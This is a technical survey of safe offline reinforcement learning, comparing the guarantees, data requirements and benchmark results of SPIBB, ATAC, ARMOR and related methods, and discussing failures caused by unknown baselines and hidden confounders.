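The last experiment uses a simulated helicopter with continuous position and speed, so visits to each state can't be counted exactly. The researchers counted nearby logged states instead and combined SPIBB with a deep Q-network, a standard method that estimates the value of actions with a neural network. Over 300 training runs at each setting, the plain network did worse than the baseline on average. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average with a threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of 8 or more. The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states, so it gives no guarantee here.

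The guarantee also doesn't cover the relaxed variant, which was safer and performed better than the proven version in most of the tests on the grid and the random environments. An operator choosing between the two based on these tests would pick the relaxed variant, even though it has no proof.

### The soft variant and its failed proof

SPIBB treats a pair with 19 visits completely differently from one with 21 if the threshold is 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. In each state, the new policy has to satisfy

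Σ over actions a of e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − baseline(a|s)| ≤ ε

where e(s,a) is the error margin for the pair and ε is the budget. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Moving probability to an action with 10,000 visits therefore costs a tenth as much as moving it to one with 100. Small changes are possible everywhere, and large ones where the data are plentiful.

Nadjahi and colleagues describe the method as provably safe, but the main theorem assumes a limit on how uncertainty spreads. From any state and action, the expected error margin at the next step must be less than 1/γ times the current margin. At a discount factor γ of 0.95, that allows an increase of about 5%.

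*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple environment that breaks the assumption. Its starting state has a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. With 25 final states and 10,000 visits to the start, each final state receives about 400 visits. The margin at each final state is then five times as large as at the start, far more than the permitted 5% increase. At any discount factor above 0.71, two final states are enough to break the assumption. It also failed in the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, where Scholl and colleagues found no discount factor above 0.6 for which it held at every state-action pair.

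The theorem holds when its condition is met, but that condition fails in ordinary environments, so the theorem provides no guarantee there. This failure doesn't show that the soft method produces bad policies. Scholl and colleagues note that two later works had repeated the claim of provable safety.

Their repair builds on a second theorem in the original paper, which doesn't need the assumption. It requires that in every state the new policy favours actions that were better than average under the baseline. The original algorithms don't enforce this if they run for more than one round of improvement. The repaired method, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, adds it as a constraint. It also estimates the value of each action by averaging the returns that actually followed it in the logs, because the statistical inequality in the proof applies to averages of independent observations and not to values computed from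 a fitted model. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ε·Gmax / (1−γ)

where Gmax is the largest absolute return in any single run. The proof still needs independent returns for each pair, and returns from overlapping stretches of one long run are not independent.

Scholl and colleagues first compared the methods with settings tuned for performance. The soft methods performed best with the failure probability set to 1, at which the theorem guarantees nothing. A new heuristic without a proof performed best in the SPIBB family on both benchmarks, and the repaired method performed slightly worse than the unrepaired one.

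They then tested settings that make the guarantee meaningful. The test environment, Wet Chicken, is a river of 25 squares where a paddler earns more the closer the boat gets to a waterfall, but goes back to the start after falling over it. The baseline has a return of 29.5, compared with 20.7 for random paddling and 43.1 for the optimal policy. They allowed a loss of 8 from the baseline, so the guaranteed return is 21.5, only 0.8 above random paddling.

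Even this weak guarantee would require about 2 million visits to each state-action pair for SPIBB. The paper gives 1,832,114, but that matches a failure probability of 0.95; the stated 0.05 gives 2.07 million. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of the test because it would have returned the baseline. The table shows the average return in the worst 1% of 10,000 repetitions for the remaining methods.

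| Logged steps | Adv-Soft-SPIBB | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, variance-based margin | DUIPI | DUIPI's computed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The repaired method was safe throughout, but with 10,000 steps it gained almost nothing. A margin that accounts for how much the returns vary did better with large datasets, and the guaranteed 21.5 stayed the same.

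DUIPI, an older method, estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of it. With a million steps, it computed a floor of 37.6 on the return, well above the baseline's return. A floor on the return resembles an absolute guarantee more than a relative one. But DUIPI assumes that the values follow a normal distribution and ignores correlations between them, so the floor is approximate, not proven. All the bounds held in every repetition, although the settings allowed failures in up to 1% of them. Scholl and colleagues take this as a sign that the bounds may be too loose.

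### Tighter bounds and fewer changes

Better statistics can make the guarantees more useful. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) derives a tighter bound for SPIBB, which *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) describes as the best known. In the 25-state example, this bound lowers the requirement from 32.8 million visits per pair to about 13 million. At a threshold of 20, the slack is still about 63 times Vmax before subtracting the predicted improvement. Better statistics shrink the logarithmic part of the formula, but the required number of visits also scales with the inverse square of the tolerated loss and the square of the horizon, which contribute factors of 100 and 400 in the example.

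Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, make fewer changes instead. Their method, Decision Points RL, looks for actions with at least m visits whose average logged return is no worse than the baseline's average in the same state. States with such an action are the decision points. The method recommends changes only there and everywhere else defers to whoever or whatever is currently in charge. For this reason it doesn't need to know the baseline's action probabilities. With finitely many states, the permitted loss is

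[Vmax / (1−γ)] · √[ (1/m) · ln(C/δ) ]

where C is the number of pairs with at least m visits. The total number of states no longer appears.

If all 100 pairs in the example qualify, each needs about 304,000 visits, roughly a hundredth of what SPIBB requires. If only five qualify, each needs 184,000. Restricting the changes to five pairs therefore cuts the requirement by only about 40%, because it grows logarithmically with C. Most of the gain over SPIBB comes from the smaller constant and from removing 2^S. With a threshold of 50 visits and all 100 pairs qualifying, the guarantee would still permit a loss of 7.8 times Vmax.

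Decision Points RL suits a baseline that is good overall but makes the same mistake repeatedly in a few places. Sharma and colleagues tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with a "careless" expert, which acts optimally except in a few states where it takes the worst action 90% of the time. The method matched the others on average and did better in the bad runs. They also applied a version for continuous states to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method with a higher estimated return than the clinicians' decisions. They estimated that return from old records without treating any patients, so the result depends on the estimate being right. The list of proposed changes is short enough for a doctor to review each one.

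Engelen and colleagues reduce the data requirement by using what engineers already know about the environment. If a component fails with the same probability in many states, one estimate can use the logs from all of them. In the extreme case where all 100 pairs in the example shared the same probabilities, 13 million visits in total would be enough, instead of 13 million for each pair. The method also discards actions that can't be optimal under any transition probabilities, which requires no data. In their experiments, Engelen and colleagues report needing several orders of magnitude less data for the same guarantee. However, the operator has to be right about which probabilities are shared, and Engelen and colleagues observe that in practice researchers still set the threshold by hand instead of using the sample size the theory requires.

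All these theorems except the continuous version of Decision Points RL assume a finite list of states, but a plant with 80 continuous sensor readings has no natural list of 25 states to count. *Deep SPI* (2025), which extends safe policy improvement to learned models of the environment, points out that the standard methods don't consider how to learn a compact description of the state.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object to calling SPIBB "safe" because it relies on the baseline being safe already and puts no lower bound on the new policy's safety. They add a shield, which removes dangerous actions before the improvement step. The user specifies the unsafe states and the target states. The method uses the logs to compute an interval for each transition probability, then uses these intervals to compute each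 action's worst-case chance of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state. It blocks actions for which this chance is too low. In tests on four benchmarks, the shielded version of SPIBB was usually safer and had better average and worst-case returns, especially with little data.

The shield's threshold doesn't depend on how well the baseline performs, so this part of the guarantee is absolute, but it covers the chance of avoiding harm, not the return. The shield requires the user to know which transitions are possible, and it considers only the risk from the current state onwards. It also needs enough data to narrow the intervals around the transition probabilities. If each action in the 25-state example can lead to four states, 1,000 visits to a state-action pair determine each probability to within about 7 percentage points, while 20 visits leave a margin of 49 points either way.

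## Why can a method with a guarantee still do worse than the deployed policy, or no better?

Most offline methods outside the safe policy improvement family don't compare the new policy with an old one. They look for a policy that would do acceptably even in the worst case consistent with the logs. Such a policy can still be much worse than the one it replaces. Two methods, ATAC and ARMOR, prevent this by comparing the new policy with the old one during the search. However, keeping the old policy often satisfies their guarantee as well as any change would.

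### Planning for the worst case

Suppose an operator must choose between two actions, with no later steps. The deployed action came into use recently, so the logs contain little data on it, and its return could be from 0.2 to 0.9. The alternative has a longer record, and its return is between 0.3 and 0.4. Any combination of values in these ranges is possible.

Under absolute pessimism, the operator compares only worst-case returns, which are 0.2 for the deployed action and 0.3 for the alternative, and so switches. If the true values are 0.7 and 0.35, the switch halves the return. The guarantee still holds, because the alternative earns at least 0.3, but it doesn't ensure that the alternative does as well as the deployed action.

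Under relative pessimism, the worst case for switching is that the alternative earns 0.3 and the deployed action 0.9, an advantage of −0.6. Switching with probability p has a worst-case advantage of −0.6p, and staying has an advantage of 0, so the operator stays. But if the deployed action's true value were 0.25 and the alternative's were 0.35, staying would forgo a gain of 0.1.

There is a limit to what absolute pessimism can lose. If the true environment is in the version space, then

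J(new) ≥ worst-case return of new ≥ worst-case return of deployed

where the last step holds because the new policy has the highest worst case of all. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the deployed policy's true return and its own worst case, which is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in the example. Xie and colleagues trace this kind of degradation to logs that don't cover everything the running policy does, either because there are too few of them or because another policy produced them. Recent records of the deployed policy would close most of the gap. If they showed that its return was at least 0.65, absolute pessimism would keep it as well.

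### How practical methods approximate absolute pessimism

Few practical methods search the version space directly. A common shortcut is to subtract a penalty from each estimated value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

value of action a in state s = estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − Γ(s,a)

where the penalty Γ grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. With a single state, this reduces to the rule in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), which scores each action by its estimated reward minus an allowance for uncertainty. Take a penalty of 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits. An action that averages 0.8 over 4 visits scores 0.3, while one that averages 0.7 over 400 visits scores 0.65 and wins.

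Other methods lower the value function itself, as CQL does for actions that the logs don't support. Behaviour constraints, like those in BCQ, keep the policy close to the logged actions, so it avoids most of the states and actions where the worst case would be bad.

All of these can be loose approximations. An appendix to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* derives the set of models that BCQ and several similar methods implicitly guard against. For state-action pairs in the logs, the models in this set differ only in their rewards, not in their transitions. These methods therefore treat a transition as certain even if it appears only once in the logs, and their "worst case" leaves out some cases that could happen.

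Bhardwaj and colleagues note that a tighter lower bound generally leads to a better policy. But even a perfectly tight lower bound on the new policy's return would show that the new policy is better only if the bound exceeded the deployed policy's return. In the two-action example, the tight bound is 0.3 and the deployed policy's return is 0.7.

### ATAC: pessimism relative to the behaviour policy

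Adversarially Trained Actor Critic, or ATAC, is the method of Cheng and colleagues. The actor is the policy π. The critic is a function f(s,a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Training uses two quantities, both averaged over the logs:

L(π,f) = average of f(s, π's action) − f(s, logged action)

E(π,f) = average squared difference between f(s,a) and the expected reward plus γ times f at the next state

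L measures how much higher the critic scores π's actions than the logged ones. E, the Bellman error, measures how inconsistent the critic is with the logged rewards and transitions. For each policy, the critic is the function that minimises L + βE, so it makes the policy look as bad as the logs allow. The weight β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the logs constrain the critic. The method then chooses the policy with the highest L when each policy is scored by its own critic.

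With unlimited data, a short proof shows that the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy:

1. For the true value function Q of a policy π, L(π,Q) equals (1−γ)[J(π) − J(behaviour)]. This is a standard identity, the performance difference lemma.
2. Q has no Bellman error, and it is among the functions the critic can use. The minimising critic f therefore has L + βE no higher than L(π,Q). Since E can't be negative, L(π,f) ≤ (1−γ)[J(π) − J(behaviour)].
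3. For the behaviour policy itself, L is 0 whatever the critic is.
4. The chosen policy has the highest L, so its L is at least 0. By step 2, its return is at least the behaviour policy's.

The guarantee holds for every β. At β = 0 the rewards have no effect on the critic, and the only policy that can't look worse than the logged behaviour is a copy of it, so ATAC becomes an imitation method. Raising β rules out more critics and leaves room for improvement. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at zero and increasing β until performance drops, but this requires running each trial policy on the live system.

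CQL has no such safe starting point. Cheng and colleagues show that if CQL also ignores the rewards and transitions, its critic assigns the same value to every action in a logged state, so the resulting policy is arbitrary.

With a finite number N of logged steps, ATAC's guarantee relative to the deployed policy has a slack made up of a term proportional to 1/√N, a term proportional to β/N, and any error from imperfect optimisation. ATAC can also guarantee performance relative to the best policy the data covers, but this requires β to grow as N^(2/3). The slack in both guarantees then shrinks only as 1/N^(1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data. If β grows no faster than √N, the same cut in the guarantee relative to the deployed policy takes 100 times as much. An operator who wants to compete with the best covered policy therefore has to accept a weaker guarantee relative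 to the deployed one.

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on 24 D4RL datasets and built a second version that differs only in using absolute pessimism. They chose β separately for each version and dataset by running the policies in the simulator. The table gives median scores over ten training runs for some of the datasets, on the same 0-to-100 scale as before.

| Logs | Behaviour policy | ATAC | Absolute version |
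|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert runs | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Hopper, medium and expert runs | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Hopper, medium runs | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Robot hand opening a door, expert runs | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| Robot hand moving a ball, human demonstrations | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Eight of the datasets contain human demonstrations. On the other 16, ATAC beat the behaviour policy 14 times and the absolute version beat it 10 times, even with the best β for each. This is the clearest experimental sign that absolute pessimism can lose to the old policy where relative pessimism doesn't. Absolute pessimism isn't worse on every dataset, though, and the medium Hopper logs are an exception.

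On all eight datasets of human demonstrations, both versions did worse than the behaviour policy, as did every other method compared. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these datasets violate the proof's assumption that the behaviour policy is one of the policies the method searches. Those policies all depend only on the current state, whereas a person's next move can also depend on what happened earlier.

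The scores also depend on choosing a good β and finishing the training. Cheng and colleagues scored the policies from all their β settings at every stage after the first 100 rounds. With the mixed-quality Walker2d logs, the median policy earned about 4.5 times the behaviour policy's return, but at least 30% of the policies earned almost none of it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since many of these policies came from unfinished training or a badly chosen β.

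### ARMOR: an arbitrary reference policy

ATAC's guarantee compares the learned policy only with the policy that produced the logs, called the behaviour policy. If the engineers have since installed a better controller, the learned policy may do worse than that controller. ARMOR extends the guarantee to any reference policy, as long as the program can query what that policy would do in any state. Xie and colleagues call this strong policy improvement, and use "weak" for guarantees that hold only against the behaviour policy, including safe policy improvement.

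ARMOR starts with a class of possible models and scores how poorly each one fits the logs. Each logged step adds two terms to a model's score. The first is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the next state, and the second is the squared error in its predicted reward, divided by the square of the largest possible return. The version space is the set of models whose scores are within a margin α of the lowest. If the class includes the true environment and α is large enough, the version space also includes it with probability at least 1 − δ.

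The method then solves a two-player game. One player picks a policy, and an adversary responds with the model from the version space in which that policy does worst compared with the reference. Petrik and colleagues used this objective for problems with finitely many states. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply it to general classes of models and don't require the reference policy to be the source of the data. The same short proof of "never worse" applies. Keeping the reference gives an advantage of 0 in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage can't be negative, and therefore neither can its true advantage.

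The proof uses the logs only to determine the version space. The logs don't need to contain any action that the reference policy would take.

The five-cell example from the start of the report, where the logged policy always goes left and the reference always goes right, shows how this works. Suppose the version space has just two models. In one, the right end pays 1.0, and in the other it pays nothing. Ignoring discounting, the advantages over the reference are:

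| Policy | Right end pays 1.0 | Right end pays 0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ARMOR therefore goes right, while absolute pessimism goes left, because left earns 0.1 in both models and right might earn nothing. ARMOR copies the reference because the data can't rule out that the reference is good, even though they don't establish that it is. If the right end gave no reward, ARMOR would still go right and earn 0 when it could have earned 0.1. The guarantee would still hold, since the reference would also earn 0.

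### The comparator guarantee has two coverage terms

Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove a comparator guarantee. For any policy π in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(new) ≤ constant × [ √C(π) + √C(reference) ] × [ Vmax/(1−γ) ] × √( ln(|M|/δ) / n )

where |M| is the number of models in the class and n the number of logged steps. C is a form of the concentrability coefficient that compares a model's errors along a policy's path with its errors on the logs. It never exceeds the ordinary coefficient and can be much smaller.

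The reference appears in the bound because ARMOR ranks policies by their advantage over it. Following the proof, the shortfall J(π) − J(new) is at most

[ J(π) − J(reference) ] − minimum over M of [ J(π in M) − J(reference in M) ]

This is the difference between π's true advantage and its worst-case advantage. It is small only if every model in the version space predicts both policies' returns roughly correctly, so the data must cover both policies.

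Suppose the comparator's coefficient is 4. If the reference is the behaviour policy, its coefficient is 1, and the bracket is 2 + 1 = 3. If the reference is a newer controller with a coefficient of 100, the bracket is 2 + 10 = 12. The slack is then four times as large, and offsetting the increase takes 16 times as much data. In the five-cell example, the reference's coefficient is infinite, so the comparator guarantee gives no finite bound.

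An operator whose logs predate the current controller therefore has to choose which policy ARMOR uses as its reference. If it is the deployed policy, ARMOR guarantees that the new policy is no worse than the deployed one, but the guarantee of matching the best covered policy may become worthless. Using the behaviour policy instead restores that guarantee, but the new policy could then be worse than the deployed one.

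The two guarantees also place different requirements on the margin α. The comparator guarantee requires α to be a fixed multiple of ln(|M|/δ), whereas "never worse" holds for that value or any larger one. A larger α admits more models to the version space, which makes the method more conservative. If the version space is large enough, the method may find nothing safer than copying the reference, which is one reason "never worse" holds for such a wide range of α.

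### Why "never worse" often means "no better"

ARMOR can guarantee an improvement only if a single policy beats the reference in every model in the version space. If every alternative fails to beat the reference in at least one model, the best worst-case advantage is 0, which the reference itself achieves.

One consequence is easy to prove. Suppose the reference is the optimal policy for some model M₀ in the version space.

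1. By the definition of optimal, no policy has a higher return than the reference in M₀.
2. Every policy's advantage in M₀ is therefore 0 or less, and so is its worst-case advantage over the whole version space.
3. The reference has a worst-case advantage of exactly 0, so it is already a solution, and no policy comes with a guaranteed gain.

It doesn't matter how likely M₀ is, or how many other models would favour a change. A single model is enough.

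For many industrial controllers, it may be impossible to guarantee an improvement from the logs alone. An engineer builds a model of the plant, checks it against measurements, and computes the best controller for that model. As long as the logs are consistent with the model, no method can use them alone to rule out that the controller is already optimal.

Suppose that 80% is the best fan speed in the engineer's model of a cooling plant, but the logs are also consistent with a second model in which 60% is much better.

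| Fan speed | Return in the engineer's model | Return in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (deployed) | 60 | 62 |
| 60% | 58 | 75 |

Switching to 60% would gain 13 in one model and lose 2 in the other. An engineer who thought the model with the gain was 90% likely would expect to gain 11.5, and would probably want to try it. ARMOR keeps the fans at 80% because a version space includes or excludes each model without assigning it a probability.

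More logs from the same controller don't help if the two models differ only in what they predict at 60%, a speed the controller never uses, because both models then stay in the version space.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a more general result, the fixed-point lemma. It defines a policy's score in each model as its return in that model plus any number that depends only on the model. If a policy has the highest worst-case score over some or all of the version space, no other policy can have a higher return in every model there. A policy that did would also have a higher score in every model, and so a higher worst-case score.

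Different choices of the added number give familiar policies. Adding nothing gives absolute pessimism, so a controller chosen that way can't be improved with certainty, even though it can be far worse than some other policy in the real environment. Subtracting the return of a reference gives ARMOR's own output, so running ARMOR again on its result with the same logs can't guarantee a further gain. Restricting the score to a single model gives the result about engineered controllers. It also covers the most optimistic choice, picking the most favourable model and installing its optimal policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this limit to uncertainty that offline data can't remove, rather than to a defect in the algorithm.

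A deployed policy can be suboptimal in every model and still have no alternative that is certain to beat it. Suppose it earns 2 in each of two models. Action a earns 3 in the first model and 0 in the second, while action b earns 0 in the first and 3 in the second. Each action therefore beats the deployed policy in only one model. Tossing a coin between them earns an average of 1.5 in both, and no other mixture beats 2 in both.

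A guaranteed gain is possible when the old policy is wasteful in every model consistent with the data. If a controller keeps a valve open, and closing it saves energy without warming the room in every such model, then closing it is safe. The careless expert in the tests of Decision Points RL, who repeatedly took the worst action in a few states, is a similar case. A company that has spent years tuning its controller has probably removed most mistakes of this kind.

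A policy can improve on the reference even when no gain is guaranteed. Several policies can tie with a worst-case advantage of 0, and one of them may do better than the reference in the real environment, but the theorem gives no way to tell which.

### How ARMOR performed

The version that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested replaces the exact game with neural networks for the policy, the critics and one model of the environment, which serves as the adversary. It alternates between training them. A weight β again controls how pessimistic the method is.

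The main test of the guarantee used 14 D4RL datasets. Six come from Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the other eight are the robot-hand datasets that include human demonstrations, where ATAC had failed. The reference policy was trained to imitate an expert, using separate expert data, so it often took actions that the logs didn't contain. The program learned a correction to add to the reference's actions instead of a new policy.

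ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets over a range of β values, and better on 5. On 12 datasets, the reference was better than the policy ARMOR had learned from the logs without using the reference. The guarantee is most valuable in such cases, because an ordinary offline method would have replaced a good policy with a worse one.

A new policy counted as "no worse" if its confidence interval overlapped the reference's, which can happen even when its average is lower, especially with few training runs. A program that returned the reference unchanged would also have scored 14 out of 14. The 5 strict improvements, where the intervals didn't overlap, are better evidence that ARMOR learned something. Bhardwaj and colleagues fairly point out that a near-expert reference leaves little room for improvement, but so do well-tuned industrial controllers.

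ARMOR improved a lot on poor references. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried two, a clone of random behaviour and a hand-written rule that picks the largest or smallest action by coin toss, and both scored close to 0. For each reference, the table gives ARMOR's best score over ten values of β. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which ARMOR learned a correction to a clone of the logged behaviour.

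| Logs | From random behaviour | From the coin-toss rule | From a clone of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 40.8 | 37.0 | 65.3 |
| Walker2d, medium | 23.6 | 55.9 | 79.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 1.2 | 19.1 | 45.2 |
| Hopper, mixed quality | 57.6 | 79.5 | 68.4 |
| Walker2d, mixed quality | 16.6 | 64.8 | 50.3 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed quality | 8.2 | 17.6 | 36.8 |

Beating the reference is little evidence of a good policy if the reference is bad. In 10 of 12 comparisons on the same logs, a poor reference led to a lower score than the clone did, even though picking the best of ten settings inflates the results from poor references. With random behaviour as the reference on the medium HalfCheetah logs, ARMOR met its guarantee by scoring 1.2 against the reference's −0.1, but the same data could have produced a policy that scores 45.

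In practice, the guarantee also depends on details that the theorem doesn't cover. When Bhardwaj and colleagues started the policy as an imitation of the reference, fitted on the lower-quality logs, instead of learning a correction, it matched the reference on some tasks and fell far below it on others. They also note that the guarantee covers the choice of the pessimism weight but the remaining settings still need tuning, and that the guarantee breaks if the adversary is too weak, because the proof needs the true worst case over the version space. For example, if training stops at a model in which the new policy seems to gain 0.05, but the policy loses 0.30 in another allowed model, the program accepts a policy that could be worse than the reference.

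A further experiment suggests that ARMOR's good benchmark scores don't depend entirely on the theory. Bhardwaj and colleagues switched off the adversarial training of the model, which removes the guarantee, and the method still did nearly as well, as the relaxed variant of SPIBB did without a proof. On the mixed-quality Hopper logs, its average score fell from 97 to 83 and its results varied much more between runs, but on several datasets the change made hardly any difference. The researchers conjecture that the critics, which were still trained to be pessimistic, provided enough protection.

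### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

An operator could also want to avoid missing a much better policy. Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the return of the best policy for the same environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the minimax policy as the one with the smallest worst-case regret over a class of models.

In the two-action example, this goal leads to a third answer. Staying with the deployed action has a worst-case regret of 0.2, which occurs when it earns 0.2 and the alternative earns 0.4. Switching has a worst-case regret of 0.6, which occurs when the deployed action earns 0.9 and the alternative earns 0.3. Choosing the alternative a quarter of the time gives an expected regret of 0.15 in both cases.

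| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case advantage over deployed | Worst-case regret | Return if the true values are 0.7 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Switch | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Switch 25% of the time | 0.225 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Each policy is the best by one of the three worst-case measures. These differences disappear when a learner can experiment, because it eventually finds out which action is better, but they can remain forever when the logs are fixed. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore argue that maximising worst-case return and minimising worst-case regret can't be ranked in general, because they are different goals. In ARMOR, the reference policy determines the goal, so choosing it means deciding what the operator wants to protect.

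The distinction also affects how much credit pessimism deserves. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu, 2022) discusses a result by Xiao and colleagues that, in problems with a single state, pessimism is only one of many rules that are equally good by worst-case regret. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that even an optimistic rule is among them. They find this unsurprising, because the rules are pessimistic or optimistic about return but are evaluated on regret.

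Pessimism does help when the comparison is with well-covered policies. Gabbianelli and colleagues study a learner that chooses an action in each round but sees only the reward of an action chosen by a separate behaviour policy. Their method deliberately underestimates rewards, most of all for rarely chosen actions. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses three actions 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 rounds, with the method tuned to the action in question, the expected shortfall is at most about 156 against always taking the most common action and about 1,480 against always taking the rarest. Without the underestimation, the standard analysis gives the same bound for all three actions, and the rarest action determines its size.

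## Which assumptions of the proofs fail in running systems?

The guarantees for SPIBB, ATAC and ARMOR all assume that the logs are a fair sample of the environment in which the new policy will run. This assumption fails in a working plant or hospital when people act for reasons that nobody records, equipment ages, or sensor readings arrive late. The theorems also assume that the degree of pessimism is correct and that the optimization problem is solved exactly, which rarely happens when training a neural network. Some of these failures only increase the slack in the guarantee by an amount the operator can calculate, but others make the guarantee false without leaving any sign in the logs.

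### An unknown baseline

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which a doctor or a shift of plant operators can't supply. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them by counting. If a state occurs 50 times in the logs and the operators opened a valve 10 of those times, the estimated probability of opening it in that state is 20%.

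They prove that a method with a relative guarantee keeps one against the true baseline when it works from this estimate. The failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where the user chooses δ′, and the slack grows by

[2·Rmax / (1−γ)] · √[ (3·S·A + 4·ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) ]

where Rmax is the largest reward and N is the number of logged runs. The number of steps doesn't appear, because the states within one run depend on each other. No setting of the method can remove the extra term. If one could, as Simão and colleagues remark, an operator could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee relative to that policy.

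In the earlier example with 25 states and 4 actions, with δ′ = 0.025, keeping the extra slack to a tenth of Vmax takes about 63,000 independent runs, where Vmax is Rmax/(1−γ), the largest return the rewards allow. A plant that never stops has only one run. Splitting 20 months of its logs into days would give about 600 runs, but they would not be independent, and even 600 independent runs would leave an extra slack slightly above Vmax. Simão and colleagues also justify one step of the proof only in words. The estimate comes from the same logs that the proof compares it with, and they reason that this dependence can only reduce the error.

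The method works much better than the bound suggests. Simão and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of logs at each size on the simulated helicopter, where the true baseline has a return of 2.27, and cloned the baseline with a neural network.

| Method | Average return, 3,000 steps | Policies above the true baseline | Average return, 10,000 steps | Policies above the true baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
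| Clone alone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, clone | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft variant, true baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft variant, clone | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |

In the helicopter test, SPIBB performs almost as well without knowing the baseline when it has 10,000 steps of data. With 3,000, its average gain almost disappears and about two in five of its policies are worse than the baseline. The theorem doesn't apply to the helicopter's continuous states. The test is also easier than most real applications, because the baseline is a fixed program that reacts only to the recorded state.

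### Hidden information

Counting how often people chose each action doesn't reveal why they chose it. All the methods above assume that whatever followed an action in the logs would also follow if the new policy took that action in the same recorded state. This assumption fails when a person's choice depended on something they knew that also affected the result but is missing from the log. Statisticians call this an unobserved confounder.

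Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts, but doctors can see that half are robust and half are frail. A drug lowers the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in both groups, and the doctors give it mainly to robust patients.

| Patients | Recover without the drug | Recover with the drug | Share given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 robust | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 500 frail | 40% | 30% | 20% |

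Of the 400 robust and 100 frail patients who receive the drug, 320 + 30 = 350 recover, or 70%. Of the 500 patients who don't receive it, 90 + 160 = 250 recover, or 50%. In the log, a harmful drug therefore appears to raise recovery by 20 percentage points.

A learner trained only on the charts would give everyone the drug and predict a recovery rate of 70%. The true rate would be 55%, below the doctors' 60%, so a relative guarantee would fail. More data wouldn't help, because with a million patients the error margins would shrink around the wrong number and the version space would almost certainly exclude the true environment.

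Hidden information can also put the new policy at a real disadvantage. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes how the old decision-maker may have used a fact that is missing from the records, which are all the new policy has. If the drug helped frail patients and harmed robust ones, doctors who could tell them apart might do better than any policy based on the charts.

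Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, obtain a guarantee by limiting the strength of the hidden influence. They assume a number Γ, at least 1, such that

1/Γ ≤ (true odds of the treatment) / (odds estimated from the recorded facts) ≤ Γ

At Γ = 1 there is no hidden influence. In the example, the estimated odds of getting the drug are 1 to 1, while the true odds are 4 to 1 for robust patients and 1 to 4 for frail ones, so Γ = 4 is large enough.

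A standard way to estimate a policy's value is to weight each logged patient by 1 divided by the estimated probability of the treatment that patient received. Here every weight is 2. Given Γ, the correct weight could be anywhere from 1 + 1/Γ to 1 + Γ. Kallus and Zhou look for the policy with the largest advantage over a baseline under the least favourable weights in that range. This is relative pessimism again, except that the uncertainty doesn't vanish as the logs grow. If the baseline is to give nobody the drug, their formula produces these figures:

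| Γ | Recovery if everyone gets the drug, worst case | Recovery if nobody does, best case | Worst-case advantage of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | +20 points |
| 1.2 | 66% | 55% | +11 points |
| 2 | 54% | 67% | −13 points |
| 4 | 37% | 80% | −43 points |

For any Γ above about 1.5, the method keeps the baseline. At Γ = 1.2, it would recommend the drug for everyone, with a promised gain of 11 points, but recovery would fall from 65% to 55%.

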